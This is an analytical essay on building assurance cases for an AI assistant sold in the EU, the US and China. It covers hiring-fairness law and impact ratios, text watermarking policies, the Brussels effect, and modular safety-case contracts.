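China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, cover services that rank or filter information online. They let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, forbid unreasonable differences in the prices offered to consumers, and protect workers whose tasks an algorithm assigns. The rules would probably apply to a recruitment website that uses the assistant to rank vacancies for job seekers. It is less clear whether they would apply to an employer privately ranking its own applicants.

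Employment law fills some of the gaps. The Employment Promotion Law prohibits discrimination by ethnicity, sex and religious belief, and bars discriminatory restrictions on rural workers seeking jobs in cities. Employers may not ask female applicants about their marital status or plans for children, so the assistant should not consider either. But none of these laws sets out a test for unintended discrimination like the EU's or the three steps of Title VII. The Chinese standard's question banks don't supply one either, because they test for discriminatory answers and do not measure who gets shortlisted.

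### An impact ratio of 0.70

Suppose an employer asks the assistant to rank 1,000 applicants and shortlists everyone above a cut-off score. The shortlist includes 300 of the 600 applicants in group A (50%) and 140 of the 400 in group B (35%). The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, so here it is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

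The ratio doesn't show whether the ranking is accurate. Suppose the 300 people selected from group A are exactly the ones in that group who could do the job well. If the same is true of the 140 selected from group B, the ranking is perfect and the disparity has another cause, perhaps schooling. If instead 200 people in group B could do the job well, the ranking has missed at least 60 of them. Computer scientists use a separate measure, equal opportunity, to compare the share of qualified people selected from each group. That share is 100% for group A in both cases, while for group B it is 100% in the first case and at most 70% in the second.

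To compare error rates, the employer has to know who is qualified, and its records of past performance may reflect managers' prejudices. Another measure is calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of success in each group. In 2016 researchers proved that calibration and equal error rates can't both hold unless the groups contain the same share of qualified people or the predictions are perfect. The company therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice. New York City and the four-fifths rule use selection rates, while EU law prescribes no measure.

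The company could repair the shortlist by lowering the cut-off for group B alone until the shortlist includes 20 more people. Or it could look for a criterion that causes the gap and remove it for everyone. Suppose it finds that the assistant marks applicants down for breaks in employment, and that these breaks don't predict performance in this job. It removes the criterion, ranks everyone again and fills the original 440 places. The last row shows an invented result.

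| Shortlist | Group A selected (of 600) | Group B selected (of 400) | Impact ratio | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 (50%) | 140 (35%) | 0.70 | 4.7 |
| Lower cut-off for group B alone | 300 (50%) | 160 (40%) | 0.80 | 3.1 |
| Employment gaps ignored for everyone | 276 (46%) | 164 (41%) | 0.89 | 1.6 |

The final column shows how unlikely the difference between the groups would be by chance alone. US courts often become suspicious when a difference exceeds two or three standard deviations. So the lower cut-off would satisfy the four-fifths rule but could still leave a disparity large enough for a lawsuit.

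The original shortlist would probably be enough for the first step under Title VII as Congress wrote it, and the employer would then have to justify the ranking. An EU court would also require a justification, though it applies no fixed threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British employment rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could satisfy, a ratio of 0.89, and thought this difference too small on its face. A ratio of 0.70 among 1,000 applicants is much stronger evidence, and the employer would have to show that the ranking was appropriate and necessary. It is unclear whether the figures alone would establish anything in China.

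With a lower cut-off for group B, nobody in group A loses a place, but some members of group A miss the shortlist with scores that would have put a member of group B on it. If the groups differ by race or sex, this is unlawful under Title VII, which since 1991 has banned adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l)). The company might argue that a ranking of CVs isn't a "test", but the separate cut-off would still be disparate treatment.

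EU law would very probably forbid separate cut-offs as well, though on different grounds. A separate cut-off is direct discrimination unless it qualifies as positive action, meaning a measure to compensate for a group's disadvantages. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex over better-qualified rivals. Article 4a doesn't change this, because it only permits processing data to correct bias, not preferring one group in hiring.

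In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German rule that favoured women over equally qualified men for promotion where women were under-represented, provided that the employer also considered reasons specific to the individual man. The US Supreme Court has also allowed some voluntary preferences under Title VII, most recently in 1987, but relying on those decisions has become riskier. The EEOC withdrew its affirmative action guidelines in the summer of 2026, and employers can no longer use the guidelines as a defence (*Red Carded*, National Law Review, 2026).

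**Ignoring employment gaps.** The assistant needs no group data to produce the new ranking, because everybody faces the same criteria and the same cut-off. The company needs group data beforehand to find the problem and afterwards to check the repair, since a language model may still react to gaps visible in a CV's dates even after the company tells it to ignore them. EU law would accept this repair and may even require it, because a criterion that doesn't predict performance is hard to defend as appropriate, let alone necessary.

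Title VII encourages the same repair, since an employer who refuses an equally effective practice with less impact can lose at the third step. But the Office of Legal Counsel also states that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, this could make an employer liable whether it adopts the alternative or refuses it. A court may well not go that far, since one of the Office's authorities for the statement is Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case.

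Changing the assistant before the next round of applications is also legally safer than re-ranking people who have already seen their results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

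The company should record why it made the change. A validation study showing that employment gaps do not predict performance in this job would help its case under both EU and US law. Retraining the model with a penalty for group differences until the ratio passed 0.80 would be much riskier in the United States. That method also needs no group data when the assistant ranks people, but the file would show that the company had tuned the results by race.

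### Differences over proof, means and goals

The shortlist that ignores employment gaps would probably be acceptable under all three rule sets, if the validation study is sound and courts reject the Justice Department's broadest statement about motive. The rule sets differ more in how the company has to prove its case and how it may arrive at that shortlist.

In the EU, data on ethnicity are often scarce, but the law now lets more organisations collect them for bias tests. Many American employers have such data, but the federal government is removing reasons to collect them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is moving to abolish the annual report on race and sex that private employers with 100 or more staff have filed for nearly 60 years, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). A separate EEOC proposal would end employers'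 duty to keep data for analysing selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

Disparity statistics remain a legal risk for employers in the United States. *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that a large disparity an employer can't explain may serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. Employers may therefore have their lawyers direct the analysis to keep it confidential. This would protect them in court, but a confidential analysis is little use in an assurance case that outsiders are supposed to examine.

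The rules sometimes differ in their goals. The Justice Department interprets Title VII as guaranteeing equal treatment, not equal outcomes, so a difference in outcomes between groups is a problem only if it points to intentional discrimination or comes from an arbitrary practice. In the EU and Illinois, an unjustified difference is unlawful in itself. Suppose that breaks in employment predict performance slightly, and that a short work-sample test would predict it just as well with less effect on women. Under the Justice Department's view of business necessity, an employer could easily defend screening for employment breaks, at least until an applicant proved that the work-sample test was equally effective. An EU court could find that the screening was never necessary. A company can satisfy both standards by using the work-sample test, so the difference is mostly one of strictness.

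Compulsory preferences are harder to reconcile. China's Employment Promotion Law tells employers to give ethnic minority applicants "appropriate consideration" in accordance with law. A 2022 EU directive requires many listed companies with too few women or men on their boards to prefer the under-represented sex when candidates for director are equally qualified. If the company built either preference into the assistant and used it for ordinary hiring in the United States, it would risk breaching Title VII. The company could instead leave the preference out of the ranking and let employers in China, or boards in the EU, apply it separately. The assistant would then behave the same everywhere, but its ranking would not be the final order of candidates in every market.

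## The view that one standard should apply everywhere

The shortlist that ignores employment gaps would probably be lawful in all three markets, so the company could rank applicants that way for every employer. Supporters of a single standard would extend this approach to everything the assistant does. The company would choose one policy for the assistant's behaviour, apply it to every user, and write one argument that the result is acceptable.

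A single policy makes testing much easier. With one policy, each new version of the model needs one round of tests, and the company can reproduce in Chicago a fault that a user reports in Warsaw. With three policies, it has to test three sets of behaviour and the mechanism that chooses between them. That mechanism might treat a French user on holiday in Florida as an American, or mistake the address of a virtual private network for the user's own. The assurance case for a single policy doesn't need any claim about users' locations.

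There is also an ethical argument, which I think is stronger. Suppose the company checked the data behind its rankings for bias, as EU law will require, but only for the EU version. A rejected applicant in Texas could ask why she got the unchecked version when the checked one would have cost little more to supply. Her objection seems reasonable, and under the principles-based pattern that would make the use unacceptable.

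### Requirements water marking

Before adopting a single standard, the company has to work out what it would contain. Software engineers have a method for this called requirements water marking, which is unrelated to watermarks in AI text. *The regulatory world and the machine* (Gordon, 2013) describes the method's aim as reducing the requirements of several jurisdictions to a single standard of care, the "high water mark".

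The method grew out of US laws on data breaches, which tell companies what to do when somebody steals their customers' personal information. Every state has its own law, and the one that applies depends on where the customer lives. The laws still differ enough that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) uses 50 questions to compare them.

An analyst first rewrites each law in a specification language with a fixed grammar and links each requirement to the clause it came from. Suppose state A requires a company to notify affected residents within 60 days and describe what happened, while state B requires it to notify them within 30 days and inform the attorney general. The analyst writes each of these four requirements in a form that specifies who must do what, for whom and by when.

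The analyst then compares the requirements across states. The two duties to notify residents match except for the deadline, while the other two duties have no counterpart. To reconcile them, the analyst sets a high mark that takes the 30-day deadline and keeps both unmatched duties, which leaves three requirements instead of four. The analyst can also derive a low mark from the more lenient versions, and the company can weigh the savings against the legal risk. Gordon and Breaux (2011), in *Comparing Requirements from Multiple Jurisdictions*, developed these high and low marks using the breach laws of five states.

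In *A cross-domain empirical study and legal evaluation of the requirements water marking method*, Gordon and Breaux (2013) then tried the full method on two bodies of law. It reduced the number of requirements by 76% for breach notification across eight jurisdictions, but by only 15% for medical record retention across four. The breach laws probably overlap more because states copied from one another. The EU, the United States and China have copied much less from each other on content and fairness, so the company should expect a reduction closer to 15%. The number of requirements also doesn't measure difficulty, since a single merged requirement can be harder to meet than any of those it replaces.

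The method can also show that no high mark exists. California requires a breach notice to say what happened, but Massachusetts forbids a notice to its residents from describing the nature of the breach, so no single letter satisfies both states. This hardly matters in practice, because a company that knows its customers' addresses can send two different letters. Gordon and Breaux found that their framework identifies potential conflicts like this, but the company still has to decide what to do about them.

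### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes adopt the strictest standard everywhere because it is cheaper, rather than for ethical reasons. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, because companies often end up following EU rules in other countries. She gives five conditions for it. The EU must have a large market, the expertise and powers to regulate it, and stricter rules than other places. The rules must protect people who can't easily escape them, such as consumers who would have to move abroad to do so. And companies must find it impractical to vary their product or conduct by market. Mergers are the clearest case of this last condition, because two firms can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe.

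Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turned the fifth condition into a comparison of costs. Once a company has built a version that complies with EU law, it will sell that version elsewhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

All the terms refer to business outside the EU. R₁ is the revenue from the EU-compliant version, and V₁ is the running cost of keeping it compliant. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate version, F is the fixed cost of making that version comply with other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two products.

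Suppose the assistant would earn €100 million outside the EU without a watermark in its text, and €99 million with one, because a few customers dislike it. The watermark costs €0.5 million to run there, and a second version would cost €3 million to maintain. Selling the marked version everywhere leaves €98.5 million, while selling two versions leaves €97 million. If an engineer finds a way to switch the watermark off for €0.5 million instead, selling two versions leaves €99.5 million and the Brussels effect disappears. Indivisibility therefore depends partly on engineering and can change.

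The effect can be partial, as it was with the EU's data protection law. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere, which the EU law had created.

For AI, they forecast that the effect would be strongest for high-risk systems, especially where compliance requires changes early in development, such as a different training process. They thought the effect was plausible for hiring software, but nobody can check that yet because the relevant duties do not start until December 2027. They expected only a very weak effect for transparency duties, since a company could add a disclaimer to its chatbot for EU customers alone. They were working from the EU's 2021 proposal, which would have required disclosure to users but not the machine-readable marking of text that the final Act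 requires.

### Worldwide marking by Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began watermarking text from its new models for users in every country. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the EU AI Act as the reason for the watermark. It explains the worldwide scope by saying that "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region", and adds that the company is still evaluating other approaches. This describes Anthropic's engineering at that time and does not claim that regional marking is impossible. In December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still listed the marks as applying worldwide.

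The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka asked why Anthropic didn't limit the watermark to EU users, since it needs no retraining. As the model writes, the watermark uses a secret key instead of ordinary random numbers to choose between equally suitable words. A reader replied that Anthropic can't know, when Claude writes a text, where somebody will use it. Limiting the watermark to EU users may also be difficult because Anthropic applies it in the model itself, and many people reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, where Anthropic may know little about them.

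OpenAI faced the same duty, but its watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex is on by default only for users in the EU, not for those in Britain or the United States, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT va bientôt ajouter un filigrane invisible à ses réponses*. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on anywhere, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. The system went live in November, according to Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*.

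At least one large provider can divide this product by market in its own apps, but doing so may not fully satisfy the Act. An American can ask ChatGPT for an article and publish it on a French website, and the text will carry no mark. Under a single worldwide policy, that text would be marked too.

The gap may not matter much, however. In OpenAI's tests, the detector found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly three paragraphs) and 80% of 200-token passages. Replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and a company that takes that view has less reason to extend watermarking to everyone.

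Two companies are too few to settle whether the 2022 forecast was right. One behaved as predicted, and the other produced a stronger effect than Siegmann and Anderljung expected. They also assume, as a simplification, that a product complying with EU law complies with all other law, and they acknowledge that incompatible rules elsewhere would undermine the effect. Incompatible rules matter little for watermarks, since a company can combine the marks that different laws require, but they matter a great deal for answers about politics and history.

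### The intersection test

It is possible to state exactly when a single policy can be lawful everywhere. Let P_j(x) be the set of responses to a request x that jurisdiction j permits. A uniform policy gives the same response to x in every market, so that response has to belong to every one of these sets. A lawful uniform policy exists only if, for every request x, the sets have at least one member in common:

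P_EU(x) ∩ P_US(x) ∩ P_China(x) ≠ ∅

The policy fails if even one request has no permitted response left, however well it handles the others. The table applies this test to four cases, greatly simplifying the law and listing only a few possible responses to each request.

| Request | EU | United States | China | Permitted in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question | Answer with hidden mark; answer with both marks | Answer with any marks or none | Answer with visible label; answer with both marks | Answer with both marks |
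| "Write a leaflet denying the Holocaust" | Accurate account; refusal (German law) | Leaflet; accurate account; refusal | Accurate account; refusal | Accurate account; refusal |
| "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?", sales to the public only | Frank account; official Chinese account; refusal | Frank account; official Chinese account; refusal | Official Chinese account; refusal | Official Chinese account; refusal |
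| The same question, with sales to US federal agencies | Frank account; official Chinese account; refusal | Frank account | Official Chinese account; refusal | Nothing |

Refusal is still allowed in the second and third rows because a prohibition forbids particular responses, and refusal is rarely one of them. If every rule were a prohibition, the company could always refuse. A duty to answer, such as the one in the federal purchasing rules, forbids refusal and leaves the last row empty.

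In the third row, refusal may be the only option. Under the FTC's proposed policy, it could be deceptive to give American consumers the official Chinese account without disclosing why.

But China also limits refusals. A model may refuse at most 15 of 300 questions drawn from a bank of questions it is expected to answer. Suppose refusal is the only response that all three markets permit for 20 of those questions. Each question passes the intersection test on its own, but a model following a uniform policy would refuse all 20 and fail in China. The test is therefore necessary for a uniform policy but not sufficient, because some rules apply to many answers taken together.

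Refusal is even less useful for job applications, because no employer would buy an assistant that won't rank applicants, even though it would break no fairness rules.

### Whether the strictest censor governs everyone

A uniform policy may be lawful in every market and still be a bad one. Adding a market can shrink the set of responses that are lawful everywhere but can never enlarge it. A single standard is attractive because it protects everyone equally, but it also extends one market's restrictions to everyone. In the third row of the table, people in Paris and Chicago lose a frank account of June 1989 that they could lawfully have received, because the company also sells in Shanghai.

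Blaze Media's *It's getting harder to prove you're human* (2026) makes a milder version of this complaint about Anthropic's watermark, objecting that a developer in Tennessee now has his code marked because of a European law. The practical burden on him seems small, since Anthropic reports no effect on quality in its internal tests, and code usually carries less of the watermark because most of it has to be exact. But he never had a vote on the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung report that Google and Facebook applied the EU's voluntary code on illegal hate speech worldwide, which raises the same problem with more at stake, since much of what European countries prohibit as hate speech is lawful in the United States.

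A defender of the single standard can reply that the company could first decide what it owes users everywhere, including truthful answers about history, and then sell only where that behaviour is lawful, instead of combining the strictest parts of every country's laws. Google did something similar in 2010, when it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and redirected users in mainland China to its Hong Kong site. A defender could also argue that a uniform restriction is hard to hide. If Americans received the Chinese government's account of June 1989, journalists would notice within days, whereas a restriction confined to one country can go unnoticed elsewhere.

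I find the first reply convincing as a defence against censorship. But if the company leaves China over a small number of political questions, people there also lose the assistant's answers about medicine, and employers lose a ranking that may have been fairer than the one they used before. If the company wants to keep both the Chinese market and its frank answers elsewhere, some of the assistant's behaviour has to vary between countries.

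## The view that a shared argument should have a module for each jurisdiction

A company that varies some of its assistant's behaviour between countries can still use much of the same argument in all of them. Supporters of a modular case would write one core argument for whatever is the same in every market and add a jurisdiction module for each rule set. For example, when Colorado replaced its AI Act in 2026, the company could have revised the US module and left the EU and China modules alone. It would also have needed a reason to think leaving them alone was safe, and most of the method is meant to provide that reason.

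The method comes from aviation. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) considered aircraft whose many functions share a set of computers and can be moved between them. Writing a safety case for every possible arrangement would have cost far too much, but covering only one would have wasted the flexibility that made shared computers attractive. Kelly therefore divided the case into modules that engineers could join, remove and replace, and extended GSN so that they could diagram the modular case.

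### What a module has to declare

Each module has an interface, which is a published list of what it offers other modules and what it needs from them. Kelly's interface has seven items, and the right-hand column shows them for an invented module about the assistant in the EU.

| Item | Example from an EU module |
|---|---|
| 1. Claims that the module supports | "The assistant is acceptable for use in the EU" |
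| 2. Evidence presented in the module | A legal review of the duty to mark AI-generated text |
| 3. Context defined in the module | EU law at 2 December 2026 |
| 4. Claims that still need support from another module | "The assistant marks its text in a machine-readable way" |
| 5. Claims that a named module supports | "People in the EU receive the EU policy" (location module) |
| 6. Evidence that a named module holds | The watermark test report (core argument) |
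| 7. Context that a named module defines | The list of the assistant's uses (core argument) |

Items 4 and 5 differ in whether the author already knows where the support will come from. Under item 5, the author names the supporting module in the diagram with an away goal, which is an ordinary goal box with the other module's name along the bottom. The argument for that goal is in the named module. Under item 4, the author leaves the goal open, and somebody else connects it to a supporting module later.

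An away goal can also serve as context. In Kelly's example, an engineer argues that a system is safe by arguing separately that each of its functions is safe. That strategy works only if the functions don't affect one another, so the engineer attaches the away goal "All functions are independent", which a separate module supports. A company that makes the case for its assistant one market at a time needs the same kind of claim about its markets.

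Authors can keep some of a module's claims private, but Kelly wanted them to publish all of its context and evidence, however deep in the argument. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first flight failed in 1996, as a warning. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4 and assumed that rocket's lower horizontal speeds, which nobody had checked against the Ariane 5's path. For an AI assistant, the equivalent might be a note, six levels down, that all the accuracy tests were in English.

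### Joining two modules

Kelly gives three steps for joining modules. The first is goal matching, in which the engineer looks for claims that either module needs and the other supports. A partial match is acceptable, since a third module may supply the rest. Two modules may also support each other, as long as no claim ends up supporting itself.

The engineer then checks the context and evidence of one module for consistency with those of the other. For instance, one module's evidence might depend on two components failing independently, while a system diagram in the other module shows them sharing a power supply. Kelly admits that this step, though easy to state, is hard to carry out.

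The third step is to follow every cross-reference and confirm that the claim, evidence or context it refers to exists in the other module. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), the current edition, adds a fourth step: checking that the matched claims are relevant and strong enough to establish the claim above them.

The engineer then records the result in a contract. Kelly's contract is a table listing the participating modules, the goals matched between them, the context and evidence that the engineer found consistent, and the cross-references resolved. The contract is most useful when a module changes. If the author rewrites the module's argument but still supports every claim in the contract, under the same context, the other module does not need another review. Without a contract, the author would have to reassess the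 whole case or assume the change was harmless.

Kelly also warns that good modules don't guarantee a good case. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, so combinations and interactions need their own modules. He regards it as a misconception that a modular case can't address the behaviour of a whole system, but it does so only if it includes these modules.

Suppose an employer in Berlin uses the assistant to rank applicants for a remote job, and people in Munich and Texas apply. The EU module justifies a ranking that ignores breaks in employment, while the US module justifies one that counts them. Each module might be sound for applicants in its own market, but the employer needs one shortlist. Neither module would address the fact that an applicant in Munich and one in Texas with the same career break would receive different scores for the same job.

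### What happened when engineers tried the contracts

In 2006, the UK Ministry of Defence paid a consortium of aerospace companies, including BAE Systems and General Dynamics, to build a modular safety argument for an aircraft system. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes the problems that followed. Kelly co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a report on his own proposal.

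The contract tables were the main trouble. The engineers weren't sure what the tables should cover and found it hard to fit everything in. The tables had no place for the reasoning that connects claims in different modules, although that reasoning can be as complex as anything inside a module. The tables were also separate documents, so a reader of the GSN diagram couldn't see the links.

So Fenn and colleagues replaced the table with a contract module, which is a small GSN argument. The goal that needs support is at the top, the goals that support it are at the bottom, and the author can put a strategy and a justification between them. Each goal has its context beside it. In their example, the module for the aircraft's applications needs the claim that the computer prevents unwanted communication between programs. The module for the computer provides a claim about partitioning, which keeps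 programs apart. But a context note deep inside the computer's module restricts the argument to two partitions, p and q. A contract that copied only the partitioning claim would suggest that every partition was covered, so the author has to include the restriction in the contract.

Fenn and colleagues also changed the test for context. Kelly had asked engineers to agree that the contexts of two modules were consistent, which would be easiest to prove if the contexts matched. The consortium found that the contexts of separately written modules never match. For example, a module about the computer may refer to operating system modes that a module about the applications does not need to mention. This mismatch is harmless as long as the contexts can all be true at once; otherwise the combined argument is unsound. The supporting claim must also satisfy the claim above it within that claim's own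 context.

The second requirement catches problems that the first one misses. The GSN standard gives the example of a goal that has to hold seven days a week, supported by an argument that covers only Monday to Friday. The two contexts can both be true, but the argument doesn't show that the goal holds on weekends.

The contract modules were still being trialled when Fenn and colleagues described them. The GSN standard has since adopted them, while keeping tables for simple cases. Industry has been slower to adopt them. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) describes practitioners who wanted to update small parts of a safety case but used none of the published modular methods. The paper suggests that the methods may be too closely tied to a particular system design, notation or set of tools, and concludes that none met the needs of a complex product line. A company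 with one assistant in three variants has a small product line, so it should expect to adapt the method.

### Norms as context

The aviation contexts describe facts, such as how a computer works. A company with markets in several jurisdictions also has norms in its contexts, and these can contradict one another. For the leaflet denying the Holocaust, an author in Germany might write "This content is unacceptable" as context, and an author in the United States might write "This content is protected". Read as rules for the assistant, the first forbids the leaflet and the second allows it. They cannot both be true, so the two modules fail Fenn and colleagues' condition, and no contract can join them.

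The remedy is to say whose norm it is and when it applies. Let F(c) mean "the rules forbid content c". The two authors have written F(c) and not-F(c), which is a contradiction. If they add a jurisdiction and a date, they get:

F(c, Germany, 2 December 2026) and not-F(c, United States, 2 December 2026)

Both statements are true, and the core argument can be joined to both modules.

A legal context needs a date as much as a place. An assistant that was on the EU market before August 2026 did not have to mark its text until 2 December 2026, so an undated context that was correct on 1 December would be wrong the next day. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) mentions that the scope of a safety case can include a time limit, such as two years. A company could instead give each legal context its own limit. The US memorandum on federal purchasing would need a short one, while the First Amendment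 will probably stay in force for longer than the assistant is in use. Dates also help with maintenance, because when a law changes, the company can search for every contract that cites the old version.

Indexing each statement to its jurisdiction stops the statements from contradicting each other, but the duties they describe can still conflict. "Chinese rules forbid a frank account of June 1989" and "US purchasing rules require one" can both be context, so the modules pass the test for joint context. But an assistant that behaves the same way in every jurisdiction can't obey both rules, because no answer is permitted under both. The company therefore needs a further argument that only one of the two rules applies to any given request.

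Sometimes two rule sets apply at once. If an American citizen applies for a job at the Paris office of an American company, Title VII covers the application and so does French law, including the EU equality rules that France has implemented. A ranking that ignores employment gaps would probably satisfy both. Where they conflict, Title VII excuses an employer from complying abroad if doing so would violate the law of the country where the workplace is. Few rules on AI content contain such a provision, so the company would have to decide which rules take priority and defend its decision.

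Indexing also turns a moral judgement, such as "This content is unacceptable", into a report about the law, such as "German law forbids this content". A lawyer can check the report, which is an advantage, but the report supports the company's ethical top goal only with a further premise about how much moral weight the law has. Some of the company's own norms can't be indexed at all. If the company believes that nobody anywhere should receive a false account of a massacre, adding "in the EU, in 2026" would make that a different belief.

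### A modular case for the assistant

Norms without an index belong in the common floor, the requirements that hold in every market whatever local law permits or demands. Suppose the company adopts four of them:

- The assistant never presents as true an account that the company has good reason to think false.
- If the law makes the assistant leave something out, it tells the user so.
- Everyone who applies for the same job faces the same criteria and the same cut-off.
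- A rejected applicant can ask for a person to review the decision.

A jurisdiction module may add requirements to the floor but may not remove any. The whole case then has eight modules.

| Module | Main claim | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | Using the assistant is ethically acceptable in each of its three markets | A new use or a new market |
| Core argument | In its standard configuration, the assistant answers accurately, ranks applicants on relevant criteria and marks its text | A new version of the model |
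| Common floor | Every variant of the assistant meets the four requirements | A new variant, or a change of company policy |
| EU | The assistant is acceptable in the EU, given the core argument and the floor | A change in EU or national law |
| United States | The same for the United States | A change in federal or state law, or a first sale to a federal agency |
| China | The same for China | A change in Chinese law or standards |
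| Location and policy selection | Each request receives the policy meant for it | A new way of reaching the assistant, such as a cloud service |
| Non-interference | A change made for one jurisdiction does not alter behaviour in another | Any change to a local policy |

The top-level module contains the company's original top goal and a strategy of arguing over each market in turn. Away goals connect this module to the three jurisdiction modules. The non-interference claim is context for the strategy, as "All functions are independent" is in Kelly's example. If that claim fails, each jurisdiction's argument may look complete but describe an outdated version of the assistant.

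These boundaries follow Kelly's advice to separate the parts that change often from those that rarely change, and to place boundaries where responsibility passes from one organisation to another. The second rule is useful when a cloud provider resells the assistant and only the provider knows where its customers are. The provider can then support the claim about location, and the company has to check that this claim is strong enough. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) similarly recommends a modular safety case for "dynamic" factories, because several firms supply the parts of such a factory and the firm that integrates them has to judge whether the whole is safe.

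The company still has to decide what goes in the core argument and what goes in the jurisdiction modules. If it put the bias checks in the EU module merely because EU law requires them, the rejected applicant in Texas, who wanted the same checks as applicants in the EU, would have a complaint. A fairer policy is to start with everything in the core and allow a local difference only where a local rule or need justifies it. The checks would then protect her too, though the company would still have to collect and use the data within US law. The ranking criteria also belong in the core, which solves the problem of the remote job in Berlin.

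In the China module, the floor's first requirement bars the assistant from giving the official account of June 1989, and Chinese rules bar it from giving a frank one. The assistant can refuse and explain that the law prevents it from answering. It can still answer many other questions about Chinese politics truthfully, such as how the National People's Congress chooses the president. But the Chinese standard limits how often it may refuse, and the authorities may also object to that explanation. If the company can't stay within those limits, a goal in the China module will have no support. The right response is then to stay out of that market, or leave it, rather than lower the floor to make the argument work.

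### One contract in full

The contract below connects the core argument with the EU module. All its figures are invented. The contract uses Kelly's fields and adds an explanation of each match, which Fenn and colleagues found missing from the tables. It also lists the core argument's assumptions about everything outside that argument.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participants | Core argument, version 3; EU module, version 5 |
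| What the core argument assumes | No local policy switches off the watermark. Employers don't add ranking criteria of their own. |
| Match 1: telling users | **The EU module relies on:** "Users know that they are dealing with an AI system." **The core guarantees:** "The chat window tells every user so before the first answer." **Support:** full, because nobody can reach the chat without seeing the notice. |
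| Match 2: marking text | **The EU module relies on:** "The assistant marks its text as far as is technically feasible." **The core guarantees:** "The detector finds the watermark in at least 95% of unedited answers of 400 tokens or more." **Support:** partial. The EU module has to argue separately about shorter texts. |
| Match 3: ranking applicants | **The EU module relies on:** "No criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage unless it is appropriate and necessary." **The core guarantees:** "Every criterion predicts performance in the job, and all applicants face the same criteria and cut-off." **Support:** partial. The EU module has to show that no less harmful criterion would work as well. |
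| Context found consistent | Model version 4 with its standard instructions; answers in English, French and German; the five kinds of job in the validation studies; EU law at 2 December 2026 |
| Evidence found consistent | Audit of the chat notice; watermark test report; five validation studies |
| Cross-references resolved | The EU module cites the core's watermark test report and list of uses. Both exist in version 3. |
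| Reasons to review | A new model version; a new language or kind of job; a change in the EU duties on marking or discrimination; a failed assumption |

The shared context limits the contract more than the matched goals suggest. If a user in Athens asks a question in Greek, the core's guarantee rests on tests that did not include Greek. Nothing in the contract is false, but the core covers too little, like the argument that covers only weekdays. The company can test the assistant in Greek, add an argument that the existing results apply to Greek, or not offer the assistant in that language.

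Match 3 shows that similarly worded requirements can differ in strength. A criterion can predict performance and still be unnecessary under EU law, as in the work-sample test example.

### Looking for the ways a contract can fail

More recent work gives the company a systematic way to challenge this contract. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, borrow the assume-guarantee contract from software engineering. A component satisfies such a contract if its guarantee holds whenever all its assumptions hold. This kind of contract is a promise about one component, whereas the contract above records a link between two modules. Each component has a module containing the argument from its assumptions to its guarantee. Separate modules contain the arguments that each assumption follows from what another component guarantees or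 assumes.

Modularity lets experts work on their own modules without knowing the others. If a component's assumptions stay the same, its module needs no further work when something else changes. McGeorge and Glomsrud also extend the method to families of product variants.

In *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), McGeorge and Glomsrud, two engineers at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, describe trying a modular approach on a self-navigating ferry. They had first attempted a single assurance case, but it needed too many elements with too many dependencies, and responsibility was spread among firms that did not want to show one another everything. In the modular version, the ferry's guarantee is that it keeps a safe distance from obstacles. The planning system is responsible for that guarantee but assumes that it receives data about every obstacle, which the sensing system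 has to guarantee. This evidence comes from one project and was reported by the people who devised the method, but an assistant sold through partners in three markets would face similar problems.

One of the two questions McGeorge and Glomsrud ask to find weaknesses is whether a guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true. For Match 2, it could, because a 400-token answer might consist of computer code, which usually carries less of the watermark. The company should limit the guarantee to prose and run separate tests on code.

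In Match 2, one module's guarantee could also be true while the claim that relies on it is false. For example, every long answer could carry a perfect watermark while thousands of one-sentence explanations of rankings carried none. The contract therefore records only partial support.

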